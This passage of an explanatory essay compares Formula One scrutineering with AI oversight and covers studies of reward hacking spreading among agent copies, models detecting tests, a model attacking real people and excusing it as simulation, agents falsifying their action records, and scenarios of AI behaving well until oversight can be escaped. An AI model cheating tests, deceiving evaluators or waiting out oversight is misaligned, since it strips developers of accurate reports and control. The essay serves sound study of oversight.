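Errors aren't random, though, because some passages are harder than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" always depends on how much agreement one would expect if they were independent, and on which models and questions one includes. Hossain and colleagues tried to control for difficulty, using the small models' errors to measure it. The correlation among leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

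A developer could look for checkers that differ more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare the writing of 38 models. Such a program can store two texts more compactly together if they share patterns. The pairs with the least in common still agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the pairs with the most in common.

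All these studies count wrong answers, not exploits, so they are mainly evidence that a model reviewing another model's work is likely to miss some of what the other missed. Racing teams share assumptions too, but the FIA can count on them to want to find fault with each other's cars.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Copies can also learn from each other while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with six leading models, fixing each experiment's design and predictions beforehand. The experiments used 20,111 AI agents (models that use tools and act on their own), counting each agent once per round it worked. Of these, 16,129 were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

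Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail that test. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test required.

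When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their members' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This resembles Horner's reason for joining in, but he was talking about a design the FIA had found acceptable. A faulty automatic test accepted the agents' cheats, which their own instructions prohibited.

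Rejection didn't stop the copying either. When a line in the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. It is hard to imagine a third of Formula One teams fitting a part the week after the FIA disqualified a rival for it. Vaid suggests that the record gives agents a working method as well as apparent permission, and a rejected cheat still shows them the method.

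The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. In every network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and the record had no labels. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But cheating didn't always spread. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated in 3,055 cases.

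Some of Vaid's agents warned the others about a faulty test, as a rival team would, and this reduced cheating. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A single warning in the team chat reduced that to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But 82% of agents still cheated if the warning came after the record had accepted the cheat. Vaid had set up certain agents to give the warnings, so the result shows that reports help, but it doesn't show that agents will volunteer them.

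Whether copies report a teammate's cheat or adopt it seems to depend on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, also found large differences between models, but in a different order. After seeing ten submissions from a model that had learned to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in about 85% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. A low rate can mean that a model couldn't carry out the cheat, but that is unlikely for a model as capable as GPT-5.5.

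The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case outside the laboratory in which bad behavior seems to have spread through a group of agents, with no evidence so far that any of them tried to report it.

In racing, exposing a cheat doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, because a selfish team will report a rival as readily as a principled team will. Among copies of a model, it depends almost entirely on what training has taught the model. If the model behaves as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's tests, 84 out of 84 copies will report the cheat. If the model tends to copy what it sees, adding more copies adds no informants and gives the cheat more copies to spread to.

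### One patch for every copy

Copies may also be much easier to fix than rival teams if a developer catches a problem early. The FIA has to enforce a new rule on 11 different cars, whose designers will each look for a different way around it. A developer that hosts its own model needs only one patch, and anything it learns from one copy's misconduct is probably true of the others.

A flawed fix does more harm when the optimizers are all copies. If a racing team finds a way around a new rule, the others usually need time to copy it, but a gap in a retrained model is in every copy as soon as the developer installs the model. It is also risky to judge all the copies by testing one alone. Vaid's agents had the same weights whether they cheated 7% of the time or 94%, but they had been told and shown different things. A developer would have to test the model alongside other agents, where it can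 see their work, to learn how it behaves in a group.

### Companies as the racing teams

Perhaps Formula One teams should be compared with the companies that build the leading models, not with copies of a model. There are only a few of these companies, they compete fiercely for customers and staff, and each would be glad to see a rival embarrassed. Copies of a model are much less like racing teams in these respects.

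If an AI company trained its model on the answers to a public benchmark, or found an easy way around a safety regulation, its competitors would have the skill to notice and a reason to say so. But this check would have the same weaknesses as it does in racing. A company that sees a rival benefit from a trick may copy it instead of reporting it, and companies that depend on one another for computing power or investment may prefer to keep quiet.

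When a model exploits an error in its training score, the victim is its developer, which puts the developer in the FIA's position rather than a team's. Competition with other companies gives the model's copies no reason to inform on each other. It still helps indirectly, because customers may leave a company whose models cheat. A developer can also have a competitor's model check its own model's work, and results from Vaid and from Hu and colleagues suggest that models can differ greatly in how readily they cheat. But leading models make correlated errors, which limits how much such a checker will detect.

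Companies also see much less of one another's work than racing teams do. An engineer can photograph a rival's wing in the pit lane. An AI company can query a competitor's model, but it can't watch the training or see what the model does for other customers. Unless the competitor lets in outside evaluators, the company may be unable to find a loophole even if it has every reason to expose one.

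## Can an AI system be inspected as a car can?

Rival teams can photograph a suspicious wing, but only the FIA's inspectors can put a load on it and measure how far it bends. This official inspection of cars at a race, called scrutineering, gives the FIA evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's complaint. An AI developer can examine a model more thoroughly in some ways, since it can copy the model, rerun it and look up every number inside, but it is much worse at working out what those numbers will make the model do.

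### Scrutineering over a race weekend

Inspectors first need to know what the car should look like. Since 2022, teams have given the FIA computer drawings of their new parts, and inspectors scan the real car with a laser to see whether it matches the drawings, according to Autosport. At the 2024 Dutch Grand Prix, the stewards disqualified Alex Albon from qualifying because the floor of his Williams failed the FIA's checks, although the team's own measurements had shown it to be legal.

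Inspectors also load-test wings and floors, but checking fuel and software requires specialists. F1 Chronicle's *How Does Scrutineering In F1 Work?* explains that fuel analysis uses instruments that separate a sample into its chemical components and identify them.

An inspection would mean little if the team could rebuild the car afterward. From the moment a car first leaves the pit lane in qualifying until the start of the race, it is therefore under restrictions known as parc fermé, French for "closed park". The FIA's *Parc Life* (2024) describes how this works:

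- Mechanics may do routine maintenance, repair damage and change the angle of the front wing flap, but most other work needs written permission.
- A replacement part must have the same design as the original and a similar mass and function. The FIA keeps the old part in case it wants to check it.
- One scrutineer watches each car and writes down every operation, while a camera above the car records the work.
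- The team covers the car overnight, and officials seal the covers. They also seal engines, gearboxes and anything else they want to keep track of, using up to 40,000 seals a season.

A team can still change the car, but it must then start from the pit lane, and the FIA publishes the changes.

The most important inspection comes right after qualifying and takes two to three hours, according to Autosport's *Behind the scenes of how F1 tech is policed*. That isn't long enough to check everything. The FIA's *Technical Delegate's Report* (2025) shows that at the 2025 Spanish Grand Prix, inspectors measured a small lip on every car's rear wing before the race, but tested front-floor stiffness on only two cars and took fuel samples from only three.

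The FIA (2023) concedes that it can't check every parameter of every car, and relies on teams not knowing which parts it will choose. At each event, it also examines at least one car more deeply, and inspectors may take apart components they rarely see. The team has to say whether its other car has the same specification, so one bad part can get both cars referred to the stewards. Tombazis called this a stronger deterrent, according to The Race's *How F1's new random 'deeper technical checks' will work*.

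Random checks can work well even when each one is unlikely to catch a trick, because a team usually wants to use the trick at every race. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of examining the relevant part at each of 24 races. If a team ran an illegal part all season, inspectors would have about a 92% chance of examining it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁴).

The method can still look arbitrary. After the 2023 United States Grand Prix, inspectors checked four cars for wear to the plank, a board under the car that wears down if the car runs too low. Two of them, Lewis Hamilton's Mercedes and Charles Leclerc's Ferrari, failed. Inspectors didn't then check the rest of the field, and RacingNews365 reports that pundits and fans questioned this.

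### Wings that pass and bend anyway

Random checks don't help much against a part designed to pass them. *What F1 is clamping down on with flexi-wings at the Spanish GP* points out that no wing can be infinitely rigid at speed, so the rules have to allow some bending. Designers want more, because a wing that bends on the straights creates less drag there and can still press the car down in corners.

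McLaren's rear wing drew attention after the 2024 race in Azerbaijan. Maher's *The FIA clampdown on F1's 'flexible wings' saga* describes a "mini-DRS" effect, named after the movable flap that drivers were then allowed to open to reduce drag. According to PlanetF1's *F1 teams set for tougher front wing flex rules*, every team had passed every static load test, so the FIA monitored several teams' wings that year to find out whether its measuring equipment had fallen behind.

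The FIA responded with stricter limits. Inspectors test the front wing of a stationary car by applying a downward load of up to 1,000 newtons, about the weight of 100 kg, at two points. In late May 2025, the permitted bend fell from 15 to 10 mm with both sides loaded, and from 20 to 15 mm with only one, according to The Race's *What you should know about F1's flexi-wing clampdown at Spanish GP*. The FIA had already tightened a rear-wing limit in Japan, but left the front wing until Spain so that teams would not have to scrap existing parts, according to Wheelz.me's *Understanding Front Wing Directive*.

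A stricter limit makes the wing stiffer, but the test still doesn't reproduce the loads of a race. The force of the air grows with the square of the car's speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wing bends 10 mm under the test load and that the air applies the same load at 150 km/h. At 300 km/h the force is four times as large, so a wing that bends in proportion to the load moves 40 mm. Designers can get more bending at speed by arranging the layers of carbon fiber so that the wing is stiffest at the two test points.

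### Suspicion without proof

Cameras can show a wing bending during a race, but it is harder to establish afterwards what an engine or a computer program did.

The FIA investigated Ferrari's engine during the 2019 season, when Red Bull asked its question about filtering the fuel-flow signal. According to an FIA statement (2020), the investigation raised suspicions that the engine did not always stay within the rules. Ferrari firmly denied this. The FIA was "not fully satisfied" but doubted that it could produce unequivocal evidence of a breach, so it settled with Ferrari on confidential terms and never gave a verdict on the 2019 engine. The settlement included technical commitments to improve the monitoring of every team's engine in later seasons, as Autosport's *FIA reaches settlement over Ferrari 2019 engine* reports. Seven rival teams objected to the secrecy.

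The Benetton case of 1994 is much better documented. The FIA had banned electronic driver aids that year, and after the San Marino Grand Prix on 1 May it asked the teams of the top three cars for their source code, the form of a program that people can read. One team complied in full. Benetton refused for commercial reasons and offered a demonstration instead, which it held on 6 July after canceling an earlier date. The demonstration left questions open. According to an FIA report (1994), the FIA's experts got access to all the code on 19 July, more than eleven weeks after the race, and only at Benetton's factory and subject to the team's instructions.

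The experts found launch control, a system that performs a racing start by operating the clutch, gears and engine speed automatically. Benetton claimed that it used the system only in testing and could switch it on only by recompiling the code. The experts found that a laptop could switch it on in seconds. The laptop's menu showed ten options, and the operator had to scroll past them to a thirteenth that wasn't visible. The driver then had to move the gear paddles in a particular sequence with the pedals in certain positions. Benetton said this elaborate procedure prevented accidents. According to Motor Sport's *Grand designs 1994*, Benetton also insisted that removing the old code would have made the rest of the software unstable, but other teams had removed theirs without difficulty.

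Charlie Whiting, the FIA's technical delegate, wrote that he was not satisfied that the car had complied with the rules throughout the race. The World Motor Sport Council didn't penalize the result, because it saw no evidence that Benetton had used the system and some evidence that it hadn't. In its ruling (FIA, 1994), the Council said that the other two teams' computers also contained a facility capable of breaking the rules. It fined Benetton and McLaren $100,000 each for not handing over their code immediately.

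Whiting and the Council had the same facts, but Whiting expected Benetton to show that the car was legal, whereas the Council wanted evidence that it wasn't. Reading the code could show what the car was able to do, but not what it had done on 1 May.

The FIA (1994) then required every team to declare any software feature that might infringe the rules. But according to Motor Sport, traction and launch control troubled the FIA for seven more seasons, until it and the teams concluded that they could control these systems only by making them legal. RacingNews365 dates the legalization to 2001.

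In 2008 the FIA banned traction control again, and this time it could enforce the ban because every car had to use the same electronic control unit, the computer that runs the engine and gearbox. The FIA chose the supplier and approved the software, so inspectors no longer had to search each team's private code for a hidden option. AI has no easy equivalent, because a developer can't replace the part that is hard to inspect without replacing the model.

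### What a developer can check

AI systems are inspected at much the same stages as racing cars. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after an incident.

A developer auditing an AI system has advantages over a scrutineer inspecting a car. The developer can give each of a thousand copies of the system a different task and discard the copies afterward, while the scrutineer has a few hours with a car that must race the next day.

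A developer or an outside investigator can also recreate a past event. After Mythos 5 attacked real people during the UK cybersecurity test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied its behaviour in simulated copies of the evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Nobody could rerun the San Marino Grand Prix to see whether a driver used launch control. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can also record its actions. A similar record from the car would have settled the Benetton case.

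A cryptographic hash makes it easy to check that nobody has altered a model. The hash is a short code computed from a file, and for practical purposes any change to the file changes the code, so one hash can replace many seals. But customers use more than the model itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators who test only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, and better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A developer who gives a frozen model new tools is like a team that leaves a sealed engine alone but changes the rest of the car.

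Even a very large number of tests can miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one in 1,000. At a million tasks a day, that still allows for up to about 1,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both.

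### Reading a model's numbers

The FIA's experts found launch control because programmers had written Benetton's code in a form that people can read. Training produces a model's billions of weights, and none of them has a label. A developer can look up any weight but will learn almost nothing from it.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. As a model processes text, its weights produce long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept, such as a suspicion of being tested. To check whether a pattern causes a behavior or only accompanies it, they can strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model acts differently.

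Anthropic used interpretability in its November 2026 audit of Mythos 5.2. As cheema explains, an investigator with these tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant no sign of the mental state being scored. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or that the state was unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts linked the state to a specific choice. The 43% of transcripts mentioned earlier scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

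By late 2026, researchers can use interpretability to detect a model's unstated suspicion and find some evidence that it affected a decision. But they can't use it to certify a model as inspectors can certify a wing with a gauge. Researchers mostly find what they look for, and they have no complete inventory of what a model contains, so finding no dangerous tendency doesn't prove that none exists. They also can't reliably predict from the weights what a model will do in an untested situation. In Anthropic's method, the score also depends on a judge model, which may be wrong.

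### When a model recognizes the test

A flexible wing passes its test because the load is too small or in the wrong place, just as a suspect engine could pass because it was cold. The wing responds only to the forces on it, so if inspectors could reproduce the forces of a race in the garage, it would bend as it does in the race. A model, however, may detect the test and behave differently, so more realistic conditions help only if the model can't distinguish the test from real use.

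Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer match to AI systems than any Formula One wing. Their software recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during those tests. But Volkswagen's engineers programmed this on purpose, whereas an AI model can learn to detect signs of a test without anyone intending it.

OpenAI also says its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal the test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is compatible with Anthropic's 43%, because the tests were different and a model can consider a possibility without acting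 on it.

The blogger cheema objects that Anthropic reported how often awareness shaped a choice but said little about how it changed Mythos 5.2's behavior, or by how much. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 audits and finds misconduct in ten, while awareness shapes a choice in 430. These figures would not show whether awareness raised or lowered the rate of misconduct, or by how much.

| What awareness did | Misconduct without it |
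|---|---|
| Caused all ten cases, because the model thought nothing was real | 0% |
| Prevented misconduct in the 430, which would otherwise have matched the other 570 | 1.8% |
| Prevented misconduct in every one of the 430 | 44% |

The last row is very unlikely, but the audit alone can't rule it out. A developer could narrow the range by suppressing the model's suspicion and repeating the same audits, although the suppression may have other effects.

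The first row is plausible. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and justified this belief with invalid arguments. In the original incident, those people were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. So when a model says it is probably in a simulation, this may be a sincere mistake or a convenient excuse. The researchers recommend treating misconduct as important evidence in either case.

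Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this came from improved training or from awareness of being evaluated. A stiffer wing doesn't raise this question, because a wing can't be aware of a test. Monitoring models during real use avoids some of the problems with artificial tests, but AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

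### Who inspects, and who controls the report

Formula One scrutineers answer to the FIA and can publish what they find without a team's consent, while outside evaluators of AI depend on agreements with the companies they inspect.

The terms have recently improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who worked for METR, saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

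Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. The team has six members, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. It also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate.

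A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability specialist Goodfire as its four partners. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff would spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

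| Inspectors | What they may examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| FIA scrutineers | Any part of a car | The FIA |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them |
| OpenAI's four assessors | An agreed scope for each | The assessors publish. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

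In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic soon used its right to redact and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but can't judge it, although METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wants Congress to see the full report.

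OpenAI's program has drawn more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the program falls far short. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but welcomes the choice of partners.

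On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed an AI safety pilot. The narrower scope might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it if they did. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. Apollo had at least secured the right to explain the limits of its work publicly.

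These evaluators are in much the same position as the FIA's experts at Benetton's factory, who could read the code only on the team's premises and on its terms. But the FIA could fine Benetton for the delay and, with enough evidence, could have excluded it from the championship. Under these agreements, METR and Apollo can publish a complaint or withdraw, but they can't penalize the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

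## What if a loophole's harm is hidden or cannot be undone?

When inspectors miss a loophole, people can still repair the damage later, but only if somebody notices it while it is repairable. The harm's visibility and reversibility therefore matter as well as its size. These don't always go together, since a harm can be small but permanent, or huge but easy to see.

Most racing loopholes make a car a few tenths of a second a lap faster than its rivals. The advantage appears in the lap times the same afternoon, and the FIA can ban the part or disqualify the car. Nobody reruns the races, so the five that Mercedes won before the hot test still count. But every team starts the next season with zero points, so an unfair lead can't grow year after year.

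Some Formula One loopholes can't be detected from lap times. The FIA limits how much a team can spend, but a team can get around the limit by having staff officially assigned to another department work on its Formula One car. Coop (2026), in *FIA introduces strict new rule to shut F1 budget cap loophole*, reports that the FIA has written a new rule for next season to stop such workarounds. Extra staff should eventually make a car faster, but no one can tell from lap times whether a team has hidden staff or better staff.

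### Deaths on the track

Crashes can do harm that no ruling can reverse. According to Chatham House's *What can financial regulators learn from Formula 1?* (2026), 12 drivers died during races from 1970 to 1999, and only one has died since 2000. A count by name gives seven deaths from accidents in championship races in the earlier period, and six more from accidents in practice, qualifying or testing at race meetings. The figure of 12 therefore seems to cover whole meetings but leave out Peter Revson, who crashed in a test session before the 1974 South African Grand Prix. The one driver to die since 2000 is Jules Bianchi, who crashed in Japan in 2014 and died the following year. The decline is large on either count, and it happened while the number of races per season grew.

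Many of Formula One's safety rules came after accidents. Roland Ratzenberger and Ayrton Senna died on consecutive days at the 1994 San Marino Grand Prix. The sport then restricted the cars' aerodynamics, set a speed limit in the pit lane and added slow corners to some circuits. For the next 20 years, no driver died from an accident at a championship race weekend. In 2018 the FIA required every car to have a halo, a titanium frame that protects the driver's head.

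The same meeting led to the dispute over Benetton's software, in which the FIA could at least impose a fine. It could not undo Senna's death, only protect other drivers. It could do that because the sport continues after a driver dies, so people can still study the accident and change the rules.

Crashes usually have ordinary causes, such as a driver's mistake or a broken part, so these deaths don't measure the harm from loopholes. Crashes have also killed spectators. At Monza in 1961, Wolfgang von Trips's car left the track, and the crash killed him and 15 spectators.

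In 2026 the FIA changed the rules before anyone died. About half of a 2026 car's power is electric, so a car using its battery can come up very fast behind one that is saving energy. Drivers had warned the FIA about this. At the Japanese Grand Prix, Oliver Bearman swerved onto the grass to avoid Franco Colapinto's slower car and hit the barrier at 50G, or 50 times the force of gravity. In Formula 1's *Bearman reacts to 50G crash during Japanese Grand Prix*, Bearman puts the speed difference at 50 km/h. The Race's *FIA's response to 'contribution of closing speeds' in Bearman crash* gives it as 35 km/h and adds that he bruised his knee.

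The FIA acknowledged that high closing speeds had contributed to the crash, but it had already planned to review the new rules in April. On 20 April the FIA announced several safety changes, without mentioning Bearman:

- During a race, the boost that drivers use to overtake can normally add no more than 150 kW.
- The electric motor can still deliver 350 kW where cars accelerate and overtake, but only 250 kW on other parts of the lap.
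- If a car accelerates abnormally slowly at the start, its electric motor cuts in automatically and flashing lights warn the drivers behind.
- In the wet, cars use less electric power, start on warmer intermediate tires and show simpler rear lights.

Most of these changes were due at the next race, so nobody would have to race again under the old limits. This was partly luck, because the long break before Miami was unexpected.

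According to *IA reveals full 2027 rules, drivers welcome progress* (2026), Mercedes driver George Russell said in June that the cars had become much nicer to drive. This doesn't show that they are safer. Bad crashes are rare, so it would take many races to find out.

### When the figures keep improving

After a crash, everyone at least knows that something went wrong. In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a failure that people may never recognize. He begins with the limits of trial and error. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between goals that are easy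 to measure and goals that aren't.

One of his examples is policing, where a drop in reported crimes may or may not mean less crime. Some invented figures illustrate this.

| | Crimes committed | Share reported | Crimes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Police prevent crime | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| Police discourage complaints | 1,250 | 20% | 250 |

The last column shows the same success in both cases, even though crime halved in one and rose by a quarter in the other.

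Christiano expects patching to work for a while, as people notice problems, improve the measures and forbid the worst abuses, much as the FIA does. But as the economy becomes more complex, people will need AI to work out what has gone wrong and how to fix it, and developers will have trained that AI, too, to do well on something measurable. Many people really will be getting richer, so informed observers will disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that slows down will fall behind the others. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals will work against any large reform.

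Regular revision works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the person can see the true state of the world at each check. In Christiano's scenario, people gradually lose that ability, so they may never agree that a repair is needed.

History gives some reason to doubt this. In the 1940s, George Dantzig invented a fast method for solving optimization problems, and he later used it on an early computer to plan his diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself. People often try a new method on everything and stop using it where it fails. After decades of using computers, people still value love and justice, which computers can't measure.

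But Dantzig could read the plan before he ate anything. An AI system that acts on its own may cause harm before anyone reviews its actions, and its mistakes may be much less obvious than 500 gallons of vinegar in a diet plan. Christiano's scenario also involves an economy run largely by AI, which has no real precedent.

Skeptics also ask for evidence, since machine learning was already in wide use in 2019 and some of the decay should have been visible by then if the scenario were right. Defenders point to social media, where Stuart Russell argues that a system rewarded for clicks can learn to change people's opinions, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Others dispute how far this has happened. The skeptics have a good point, because defenders of a theory of hidden harm can explain away almost any lack of evidence. A fair test would need independent measures, such as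 surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of a crime, reported or not. If such measures keep agreeing with the official figures, the scenario becomes less likely.

Another objection is that Christiano has no good reason to single out measurement. Machine learning has other weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data and trouble with cause and effect, and one could invent a story of decline around each. The usual reply is that those weaknesses should shrink as AI improves, whereas a stronger optimizer may make a bad measure more harmful.

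People who take the scenario seriously disagree about how bad it would be. Some imagine that people would live comfortably but no longer control the world's direction, while others imagine that daily life would be worse. For Christiano, the loss is that people "lose any real ability to influence our society’s trajectory".

### Learning from faults in use

The main alternative to theorizing about such failures is to release systems gradually and learn from what goes wrong, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. This made extreme caution seem sensible, and OpenAI at first held back its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers able to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

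Critics of the policy sometimes overlook its limits. OpenAI warns that findings from earlier models may not hold for later ones, and it lists "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" among the possible harms. If a future model is too risky, OpenAI may give it only to trusted users, or keep it in a secure setting and release only the technologies the model develops.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz objects that safeguards can stop working from one model to the next even if progress looks smooth. He argues that while AI is improving exponentially, anyone who waits for visible harm before responding will respond too late.

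Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics, is more confident than OpenAI. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, he compares AI safety to aviation safety. He argues that there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash. If metal fatigue brings one down, regulators require engine inspections and then deal with the next cause. Engineers don't have to wait for a crash, because they also test in advance, build in backup systems and watch for warning signs. If somebody invented flying saucers, engineers would make them safe by the same methods, and Decker expects those methods to work for AI too. He is more worried about what people will order AI to do.

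A reader commenting below Decker's essay identifies the main disagreement, which is over whether today's AI does what people want. Decker assumes that it does and that future AI will be similar but smarter, so it will too. His opponents reason the same way from the premise that today's AI doesn't reliably do what it knows people want. METR's tests favor the opponents, at least for difficult tasks, because o3 often cheated even when told not to.

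Metal fatigue in an aircraft also doesn't stop when an inspector arrives, but an AI agent might behave well during tests and badly later. It would be like a prisoner who obeys while the guards are armed but may not obey once the prisoners are stronger. Punishing every escape attempt would teach such a prisoner to wait, so the guards would see no attempts until they could no longer prevent an escape. Similarly, in Christiano's second scenario, some AI systems might seek influence and behave well for as long as that was the best way to get it. They would change their behavior only once people could no longer recover from a general failure of automated systems.

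This doesn't require the AI to hate anyone, but the AI must have goals that last beyond a single task and understand when people can stop it. Nobody has shown that current models have such long-term plans, though the models have shown some of the abilities involved. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI test, which were supposed to work separately, set up a shared message board and looked for ways to cheat the scoring. METR found 96 agents whose records of their own actions were false. The agents made little effort to hide from people, since they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Still, air crash investigators can assume that the aircraft didn't rewrite its flight recorder, and people investigating an AI can't assume the same about the records it keeps.

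Relying on warnings has another problem. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one. Governments might then refuse to pay for expensive precautions, because every failure so far had been cheap to fix.

### One failure in a thousand trials

Reversibility matters more as people repeat a risk. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials is

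1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As an illustration, if each trial has a 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 trials is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a failure means losing a race, a team can expect to lose about one race in 1,000 this way and will hardly notice. But if the first failure ends everything, the chance of getting through all 1,000 trials is only about 37%.

Real risks may not stay constant. Repairs can lower them, and more capable systems or wider use can raise them.

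| Risk per trial | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Always 0.1% | 63% |
| Starts at 0.1% and shrinks by a hundredth of its value after each trial | 10% |
| Starts at 0.1% and grows by a thousandth of its value after each trial | 82% |

The middle row is the best case for iterative deployment. With that rate of learning, the total risk stays near 10% however many trials follow. But people have to learn from trials that did not fail, since a final failure leaves no later trial to improve. They need near misses, like Bearman's crash, that resemble the real danger closely enough to learn from. If the final failure has a different cause, fixing what caused the near misses may barely reduce the risk.

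Real trials may not be independent either. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a model has a flaw that makes it fail every time, and that otherwise it never fails. Each trial still has a 0.1% risk, but the chance of any failure in 1,000 trials is also 0.1%. Copies of one model may be closer to this case than to 1,000 independent trials, although each new model adds a new chance of a flaw. The 63% therefore shows that a risk small enough to ignore once can be too large to take repeatedly if nobody can recover from a failure, but it isn't a forecast for AI.

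### Which uses of AI can rely on repair?

The lesson from racing holds well when an AI system's errors do limited harm and someone can see them in time. A programming assistant that works in a closed environment, on code that people test before using, can make many mistakes without doing much damage. Its developer can study each one and change the model, as the FIA changes a test.

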